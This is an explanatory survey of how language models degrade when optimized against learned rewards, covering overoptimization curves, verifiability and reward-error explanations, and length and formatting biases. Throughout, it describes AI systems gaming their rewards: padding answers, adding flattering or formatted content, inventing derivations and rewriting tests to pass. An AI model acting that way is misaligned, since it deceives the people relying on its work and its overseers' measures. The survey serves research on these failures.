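# Which kinds of task degrade first when language models are optimized against learned rewards

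## Learned rewards, overoptimization and checkable tasks

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it, and much of this training relies on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to imitate their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. That score is a learned reward. This kind of training is called preference optimization, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. The alternative to a learned reward is an exact check, in which a rule or a program judges the answer, for example by matching a final answer or running a set of tests.

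A learned reward only approximates what people want. Training a model against it usually improves the model's answers at first, but past some point the reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The reported damage differs by task. Chat answers grow longer and more heavily formatted, stories grow more alike, and models side with the user on questions of opinion. Performance on mathematics and code seems to hold up comparatively well. Damage may appear where answers are hard to check, but errors in particular rewards, or the way researchers measure damage, could produce the same pattern. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing where the reward comes from and how training uses it.

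### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. To turn such picks into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength r and sets the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B to

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

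Two answers of equal strength each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%.

The usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, starts from an existing language model. Engineers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. They then adjust the model to minimize, on average over all the comparisons,

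loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Minimizing the loss raises the score of the answer annotators chose relative to the one they rejected.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 for a poem and a score of 5 for a proof therefore need not indicate equal quality, and raw rewards are a poor basis for comparing task categories. The loss also doesn't account for why an answer won. If annotators tend to pick answers that are both more informative and longer, the fitted score may reward length.

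### Optimizing against it

In the reinforcement learning version, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this can carry the model a long way from where it started, so developers subtract a penalty for distance:

maximize E[r(answer)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers that π writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At 4 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is about 55 times as probable as it was at the start. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes KL. KL is also the usual measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far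 the reward has moved the model.

Best-of-N selection applies pressure without any training. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the top one. Its KL from the original model follows from N alone, by a standard formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

A thousand samples come to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It can do this because the penalized objective has a known best solution, in which an answer's reward equals β times the log of its probability ratio π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a separately learned reward.

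### The curves of 2022

Measuring overoptimization with human annotators takes a great many labels, because the effects are small and a curve needs many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the need for human labels by replacing the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimized language models of the GPT-3 family against the smaller models. The optimization raises the small model's score, called the proxy reward, and the large model's score, called the reference reward, is used only to check whether the answers really improved.

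The proxy reward kept climbing, while the reference reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the reference reward R:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a governs the early gain and b the later loss. Both formulas set R to zero for the untrained model. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they then extended the experiment to 60,000.

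Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they resisted overoptimization better. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The size of the language model mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter model had less to gain from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the reference reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the reference reward depended on how far the model had moved and hardly at all on the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

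They attribute both the later loss and b mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may tend to be better among ordinary answers, but heavy selection for length produces answers far longer than any in the training comparisons, and at those lengths the relationship no longer holds.

As an invented example of one kind of task degrading first, suppose that two task categories had separate best-of-N curves, both with a = 1, and that the reward model was worse for category B. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

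| Illustrative case | b | KL at the peak | N at the peak | Gain at the peak | N where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 0.25 | 4 nats | about 147 | 1.0 | about 24 million |
| Category B | 0.5 | 1 nat | about 6 | 0.5 | about 147 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 0.375 | 1.8 nats | about 15 | 0.67 | about 3,300 |

Category B degrades first. Its onset, the pressure at which a decline first shows, comes after about six samples. At 147 samples, category A is at its best, while B has fallen back to its starting level. Someone who saw only the mixture would report a peak near N = 15 and miss that B was already declining and that A could still benefit from ten times as many samples.

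The peak depends on the ratio of a to b, so an early peak does not by itself show that the reward is faulty. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the best-of-N curve also peaks at six samples, but because there was less to gain. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is far more sensitive to the same ratio. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing the two methods by KL. For the same reason, the KL at which fiction starts to degrade under one method cannot be compared with the KL at which code starts to degrade under the other.

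The 2022 curves pool results across a broad range of written instructions, which OpenAI had also used for its InstructGPT models. The study reports no separate curve for code or for stories. It also could not detect the errors that people make when they label, since no people took part.

### What later experiments added

DPO can be overoptimized even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, mainly on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate again rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. Under a loose KL constraint, most runs did best after a quarter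 of the data and declined before finishing their first pass through it. The smallest model began to decline soonest. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape.

Collecting fresh comparisons is the obvious remedy, because the reward model is then trained on the kind of answer the current language model writes. Gao and colleagues had calculated that if a and b stay fixed and the total distance d is split evenly over k rounds, the final reference reward should rise by b·d·log k. The second round would then add more than twice as much as the fourth.

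Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. The gap between proxy and reference rewards narrowed from round to round, and for most variants the gains flattened after about three rounds. In the first round, the reference reward collapsed below its starting value beyond roughly 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. Some overoptimization remained in every variant. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time. Models that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. The diminishing returns broadly agree with the formula, but they don't really test it, because restarting breaks its assumption that distance adds up. The language model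 had only 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by current standards.

The most recent refinement, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, is a ceiling on the achievable gain that depends on the amount of data. The ceiling grows as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. A KL budget much larger than log M risks overoptimization. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, closely match the predicted dependence on M.

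Of their 1,000 training prompts, 325 are labeled as coding, 81 as mathematics and 68 as creative writing, while more than half have no specific topic. The published fits again pool all the topics, but the formula still allows a rough calculation. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, which makes 97,500 for coding and 20,400 for creative writing. If the coding comparisons taught the reward model nothing about creative writing, and the categories were otherwise alike, creative writing would have a KL budget about 1.6 nats smaller and a ceiling about 7% lower. That difference would hardly be enough to make creative writing degrade well before coding. If the categories do have very different curves, the reason is more probably how well the reward captures quality in each, or how much the answers vary to begin with.

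### Three kinds of damage

"Degradation" covers several things that can happen separately.

Reward hacking means increasing the proxy reward through wrongly rewarded features, without doing the task better. Lambert's examples are verbose, confident-sounding answers and rare words repeated because they happen to raise the score. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples than on its training examples by the same measure. A model that hacks its reward scores higher on new prompts too, but the measure itself is flawed. The evidence for reward hacking is a proxy reward that rises while a reference reward does not.

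Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few similar answers where many would be acceptable. It can happen even when the reward is accurate. The best solution to the penalized objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If ten stories start out equally probable and one scores 0.1 higher than the rest, that story's share rises from 10% to 23% with β = 0.1, and to 94% with β = 0.02. Because each story is good on its own, the loss of variety shows only when someone samples many answers and compares them.

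The alignment tax is a loss of ability on standard benchmarks as a side effect of preference optimization. OpenAI encountered it with InstructGPT and, as Lambert recounts, mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training to repair the regressions. Even skills that the reward didn't target can decline, because the same weights serve every task. Training on example answers also causes forgetting, and in experiments from 2025 that Lambert describes, it caused considerably more than reinforcement learning did. Best-of-N is a useful control because it doesn't change the weights, so any decline under it must come from selection rather than forgetting.

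A ranking of tasks by what degrades first may therefore compare reward hacking in chat, mode collapse in fiction and benchmark losses in mathematics, which have no common unit.

### Verifiability

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and uncontroversially an answer can be shown to be right or wrong. Arithmetic is the most verifiable, since a program can compare two numbers and nobody disputes the result. Mathematics problems with a single final answer come close, though a matching answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound. Code with unit tests (small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs) is nearly as easy to check, but a faulty program can pass because the tests cover only the cases their writer thought to include. Factual questions take longer to settle, and sources sometimes conflict.

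Answers to medical and scientific questions are harder to check. Some are clearly better than others, but recognizing them takes an expert, and developers often approximate the expert with a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to apply. Everyday chat is only partly checkable. The claims in a reply about sleeping badly can be checked, but its length, warmth and layout are largely matters of taste. Competent readers disagree about which of two stories is better, and many different stories would be acceptable. Contested questions of opinion may have no right answer to check against.

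These places are approximate. They describe the task, and the developer chooses the kind of reward separately. A team can score mathematics with a learned reward, and Lambert notes that training on preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding. Currently, though, developers mostly use exact checks for mathematics and code, and learned preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A finished model that is steady at mathematics but repetitive in fiction has therefore usually been trained with a different kind of reward for each, and its behaviour alone cannot show whether the task or the reward caused the difference.

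Verifiability also determines how good the reference reward can be. In arithmetic, the correct answer is easy to obtain, so a decline is easy to detect. For fiction, the reference is a panel of readers or, far more often, another learned model. Reward models tend to share their errors, a possibility that Gao and colleagues list among the limits of their synthetic setup. When the proxy and the reference make the same error, both scores rise and the decline goes undetected.

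## Three explanations of where degradation appears

On the verifiability view, chat, fiction and questions of opinion degrade before mathematics and code because their answers are harder to check. The reward-error view attributes the order to the particular reward in use, which may have errors that training can exploit, whatever the task. On the measurement view, the reported order depends on what researchers measure and how finely, or on their grouping different failures together.

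### The verifiability view

A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, collects examples of this gap and of its opposite. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, though it would take years to learn whether the diet is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

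- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can score higher or lower instead of only passing or failing

A task with these properties allows a great many training updates, each carrying a lot of information.

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion by comparing neural networks with earlier software. Ordinary programs automated tasks that people could specify step by step, whereas neural networks automate tasks whose results people can verify. A model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. Otherwise developers have to rely on imitation, or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over. Karpathy uses this to explain why mathematics and code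 progress quickly while creative and strategic work lags.

Both essays are about how fast models improve. A task can lag without getting worse, so neither essay is a theory of degradation. Karpathy comes closer to one in a 2024 post, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), where he calls the reward model a "vibe check" on what human raters tend to like. He argues that RLHF can't run for long because the language model soon learns to game the reward model. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) describes exact checks as "non-gameable", which allows much longer optimization. DeepSeek relied on such checks to train its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and code.

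According to this argument about damage, any reward has errors at first. If a program can compare answers with the truth, developers soon notice wrong answers with high scores and repair the reward or replace it with the program. Without an easy way to make that comparison, the errors stay, and further training makes answers that score well because of them more common. Long answers, flattery and stock plots persist because nobody can quickly prove that their scores are wrong.

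Wei's fourth property, a check that closely tracks quality, is almost the definition of an accurate reward. If a task counts as verifiable only when its check makes few errors, the verifiability view becomes a special case of the reward-error view. Testing the two views against each other requires defining verifiability as a property of the task, separate from the accuracy of the reward.

People can also make a task easier to verify. Wei points out that an answer key or a thorough set of tests makes a tedious check instant. In 2024 Karpathy listed rewriting Java code in Python, along with telling a joke, among the tasks without an obvious objective reward, but a team can supply one for the rewrite by writing good tests. Teams have more reason to do this for some tasks than for others. In an April 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy attributes uneven progress to commercial value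 as well as to code being easier to judge than writing. Code might therefore degrade less partly because developers put more work into repairing its rewards.

### The reward-error view

People want an answer to be true, clear, tactful and safe, among other things, and a reward reduces all of this to one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" on this loss of information. Quite different answers can therefore get the same score. A flawed evaluator may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce. Repeatedly updating the evaluator doesn't necessarily help, since the evaluator and the language model can develop the same blind spots.

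The survey writes the error as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r* what the developers actually want and r̃ the reward in use. A large Δ is not harmful in itself. If r̃ is two points too low for every answer to a prompt, the ranking is intact and training ends in the same place. The harm comes when Δ differs between answers to the same prompt, so that moving toward a worse answer can raise r̃.

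Exact checks lose information too. A program that compares only final answers gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same reward as a sound solution. A coding agent may be able to pass a test by rewriting it. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to imperfect evaluators, learned or not, so on their account exact checks change the kind of damage without eliminating it. They associate preference training with surface exploits such as length and agreement, exact checks with shortcuts in reasoning, and tool-using agents with tampering.

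Every practical reward compresses the goal, so the hypothesis predicts degradation on every task and does not explain why fiction would degrade before code. To explain the order, it needs an additional claim about reachability, meaning how likely the model is to produce the wrongly rewarded answers.

Suppose that one answer in five contains padding and one in a million contains a trick that fools the tests. The chance of at least one padded answer in ten samples is 89%, while the chance of seeing the trick in a hundred samples is only about one in 10,000. If the reward overrates both, padding will spread first, whether the task is chat or code. Reinforcement learning can reach rare answers in stages, but the model has to sample the trick, or something leading toward it, before training can reinforce it.

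### Reward-model accuracy and the trained model

The main difficulty for the reward-error view is that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict the quality of the language model trained with it. Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred. If reward errors cause the damage, a reward model with fewer errors should produce a better language model.

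Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each time flipping a different share of the training labels. They used each reward model in turn as the reference and the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a language model against the proxy and measured its gain in reference reward as a share of the gain from optimizing against the reference directly.

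The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, but these correlations are stronger than that suggests. Still, reward models of similar accuracy often led to language models of quite different quality. Based on the linear correlations, accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation under best-of-N and 41% under reinforcement learning.

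The correlation is even weaker within some task categories. Under best-of-N, accuracy on code pairs correlated at 0.72 with the outcome on code prompts, compared with 0.61 for mathematics. Under reinforcement learning, these correlations fell to 0.53 for code and 0.15 for mathematics. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompt influence one another when a single model trains on all of them. If so, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics is a poor predictor of mathematics results in a mixed training run.

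The errors in this experiment came from randomly flipped labels. Real annotators' errors are biased in particular directions, such as toward longer answers. A consistent bias might reduce accuracy only slightly but have a large effect on training, so the correlations for real reward models could well be lower.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case, comparing two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that judge answers by writing out an assessment. They perform comparably on three standard benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The trained model's average performance on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B. Because the comparison covers only one pair of judges, it shows that benchmarks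 can miss such a failure but not how often they do.

The training report for Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) models describes a milder version. Benchmark scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a reward model with a higher score on RewardBench, the best-known collection of test pairs, did not necessarily produce a better chat model. The reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than its score.

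Benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than they predict RLHF results. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to RewardBench, strongly predict how well a reward model will select among samples. RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and the language model were trained from the same base model. This difference makes sense because reinforcement learning changes which answers the model writes, and a test set assembled beforehand may contain few like them.

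### Better measures of reward error

A defender of the reward-error view can reply that accuracy is the wrong measure of error because it counts every misranked pair equally. Confusing two terrible answers that the model almost never writes does no harm, while overrating a bad answer that the model can easily learn to write may ruin the training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors are harmless to reinforcement learning and that some even help it. Its versions of accuracy, which account for how harmful each error is, usually correlate better than ordinary accuracy with the quality of the trained language model across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, but the correlation can still be weak.

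Wen and colleagues also found that the location of the errors matters. The most informative test pairs for reinforcement learning set a highly ranked answer against a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor answers worked better for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the optimization, since reinforcement learning pushes the model further into the range of highly ranked answers, where errors in the reward have more effect.

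Accuracy leaves out the distance between scores as well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the reward over the answers that the language model currently writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

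(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the other features of the training setup held fixed.

In an invented case, a model writes answers X and Y equally often and answer Z once in 10,000 attempts. X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both rank every pair correctly and use the same range, but the second barely separates X and Y, the two answers the model almost always writes. Its reward variance is about 500 times smaller, which raises the lower bound on training time roughly eightfold.

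Training against a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, and a less accurate one can improve the answers sooner. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher reward variance could even work better than training on the ground-truth reward. Reward variance also depends on what the language model tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another.

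This explains some of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training, since a language model can do worse than expected because training barely changed it. It doesn't explain a collapse like the one in *R-Align*, where the reward was rising. Razin and colleagues still treat low accuracy as a source of reward hacking.

Reward variance still complicates comparisons between task categories. If a learned reward gives nearly the same score to all the usual answers to mathematics problems, training will change those answers slowly, and mathematics will look robust. Measuring KL separately for each category would show whether performance on mathematics held up despite large changes to the answers or because training had barely changed them.

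The reply also risks being circular. If researchers can learn that an error was reachable only by watching the damage happen, no result could count against the reward-error view. The view needs a measure of error that researchers can specify before training, and the candidates so far are only partly successful.

### The measurement view

The measurement view concerns the instruments researchers use to look for damage. It has no standard text or well-known advocate, and most of its ideas come from people arguing for something else. Lambert's lecture slides also call overoptimization a "measurement/metric problem", but he means that the reward measures the wrong thing, which is the reward-error view.

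Some of these instruments detect degradation much more easily than others. A program can count the words in a single answer, but a loss of variety can escape notice even across several answers. Suppose a model once drew on 100 equally likely plots and now draws on 20. Two of its stories will share a plot 5% of the time, up from 1%. Among ten stories, the expected number of matching pairs rises from about 0.5 to about 2, so even someone who reads all ten could miss the change. False claims stay hidden until somebody checks them, and Wei's essay example shows how much work that can take.

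Even where counting is easy, some changes take many more answers to detect than others. Suppose that answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 150. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a 10% increase in length takes about 400 answers from each model. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 from each, if the models answer separate random samples of questions. Asking both models the same questions reduces the number needed, but many competition exams have only a few dozen questions, and one extra mistake on a 30-question exam lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points.

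Mathematics may also suffer in ways that counting correct answers doesn't detect, so steady scores could mean only that final answers are steady. For example, a model may invent a derivation for a correct answer. Another example comes from research that Wang and colleagues cite on training with exact checks, where reinforcing successful attempts makes every unsampled alternative less likely, including reasonable ones.

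However, ease of detection alone would predict the wrong order. Final answers in mathematics are among the easiest outputs to score, so a large fall in accuracy there should be among the first kinds of damage reported. Proponents of the measurement view therefore have to claim that mathematics is damaged in some other way. Researchers can test this claim by applying the same measure, such as variety among acceptable answers, to every category of task.

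### Predictions

The table presents each explanation in its pure form and assumes equal optimization pressure. A "strong" judge is one with fewer errors that optimization can reach, even if its benchmark score is not higher.

| Comparison | Verifiability view | Reward-error view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task with a learned reward and with an exact check | Little difference if the task is checkable, because developers catch the learned reward's errors | Earlier damage under the reward with more reachable errors, usually the learned one | Correct answers fall visibly under the learned reward; where that count is itself the reward, damage shows only in reasoning or variety |
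| Same domain with a weak and a strong judge | Some delay with the strong judge, but hard-to-check domains still degrade first | Clear delay with the strong judge, enough in some cases to reverse the order of domains | The strong judge's advantage depends on the evaluator and shrinks when the evaluator does not share its errors |
| Factual and opinion questions under user pressure | Models give way more on opinions than on facts | Models give way on both, as far as the reward credits agreement in each | The gap changes with the measure and may vanish when researchers count changed answers the same way for both |
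| Variety in fiction and in mathematics | Fiction narrows and mathematics stays varied | Variety falls most where the reward scores equally good answers unequally, which is likelier in fiction | Both narrow, but the loss in mathematics appears only when researchers compare many solutions to the same problem |

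## Length and formatting in open-ended chat

Preference optimization usually makes chat answers longer and adds lists, bold text and other formatting. These changes are easy to count, but the counts don't measure whether the answers got worse. The added length is reward hacking if people don't want the extra detail, but if they do, the reward is working as intended.

### Reward gains from length

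In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better of two. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told to be unhelpful. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

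| Setting | Source of the preferences | Mean length in the comparisons | Mean length before training | Mean length after training | Share of reward gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 169 | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 236 | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 45 | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

To get the last column, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. If training had improved the content, answers of a given length should have scored higher afterwards. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within the bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

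The exact percentages should be read with caution. On WebGPT and Stack, answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins allowed a real comparison. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. The high figure for Stack may partly reflect a limit on answer length, which left answers little room to grow. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that tends to come with it, including useful information.

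Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a further comparison, they took the original model, sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the results with the original model's answers to 500 prompts per setting. The original model had only had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

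| Win rate against the original model (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The first two rows differ by less than the sampling error, which is about two percentage points for each win rate. So a reward based only on length reproduced most or all of the measured improvement.

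The simulated annotators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the length reward added 18 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight samples added 41 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the model reaches the target length by describing more. Without the penalty, the length reward produced much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, and its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Some of the added length may therefore have made the answers better. The result reflects worse on the learned rewards, which were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons and did no better than a target length. No people judged these answers, though, and the simulated annotators may themselves have been biased by length.

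### Countermeasures

Countermeasures against longer answers during reinforcement learning included tripling the KL coefficient, rescaling the rewards, excluding long answers from the updates and penalizing length. Wherever training succeeded, the answers were still longer than the original model's, and the reward was lower than in standard training. The length penalty prevented the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack.

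Changing the preference data worked better, but not on every dataset. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the standard model's in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. Using DPO instead still made answers longer in all three settings, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

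They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the reward models. A small additional experiment supports this. When they trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3. Reinforcement learning with this reward didn't lengthen the answers, although the answers eventually began to look strange. Harmlessness is no easier to verify than helpfulness, so the difference favors the reward-error view.

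### How a weak correlation turns into long answers

The process begins with the preference comparisons, which tend to favor longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The preferred answer is the longer one in about 60% of the training pairs in *RRM* (2024) and in 58% of the pairs in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025).

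The reward model then relies too heavily on this weak pattern. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference in score between the two answers in each pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had barely learned to tell the answers apart. In the pairs it ranked with confidence, the longer answer had mostly won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had almost always scored the longer answer higher. Among eight answers to the same prompt, length and reward correlated at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

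Optimization then greatly magnifies the pattern. Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer answers win 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The best solution to the penalized objective weights each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). With β = 0.04, the standard setting in these experiments, this turns even odds between a short and a long answer into odds of about 25,000 to 1 for the long one. With β = 1, it would reproduce the original 60:40 split. Training normally stops far short of this solution but moves toward it, and longer answers are easy to reach because almost any answer can continue for another sentence.

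By the end of training, the model's answers were longer on average than those in the comparisons, and about twice as long on RLCD. This moves the model toward the unfamiliar answers that, according to Gao and colleagues, cause overoptimization.

Training can make some answers too long even when annotators sincerely prefer longer ones. Suppose that 60% of questions call for detail and the rest for a brief reply, and that annotators judge every pair correctly. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of question apart, training will lengthen only the answers that need detail. But if it has learned only that annotators prefer longer answers on average, training will lengthen all of them, and the answers to 40% of questions will get worse.

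### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested formatting with 200 pairs of answers per feature, each pair identical except for that feature. An unbiased judge would pick the formatted version about half the time.

| Share of pairs in which the formatted version won | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
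| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

All five judges favor bold text, but they differ sharply on emojis. They were tested on the same prompts, so the nature of chat can't explain the difference. A language model trained against Skywork-Critic would probably use more emojis, while one trained against FsfairX would probably use fewer. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, but formatting was not among them. The retrained model had a weaker bias toward bold text and a stronger one toward lists.

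Such biases can come from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the list version of an answer 51% of the time. When they added roughly 500 pairs in which a list won, or 0.7% of the data, that rate rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the rate at which the model picked bold versions from 57.5% to 88%.

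Language models trained with the biased rewards used more lists and bold text. The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training. One round of this on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000. A format is easier to change than the quality of an answer, and repeated sampling gives the model more chances to find formats that score highly.

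*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often style outweighs substance in reward models' scores. GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In chat, the correct answers averaged 40, 351 and 423 tokens, respectively. Reward models had to score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one in every combination of styles.

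In one chat example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked reward model in October 2024, scored the correct answer higher in 89.0% of pairs when style favored it, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% when style favored the wrong answer. The last figure is an average over chat, safety, mathematics and code. Accuracy was only 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, because a reward model that can't find the error in a proof or program chooses by style.

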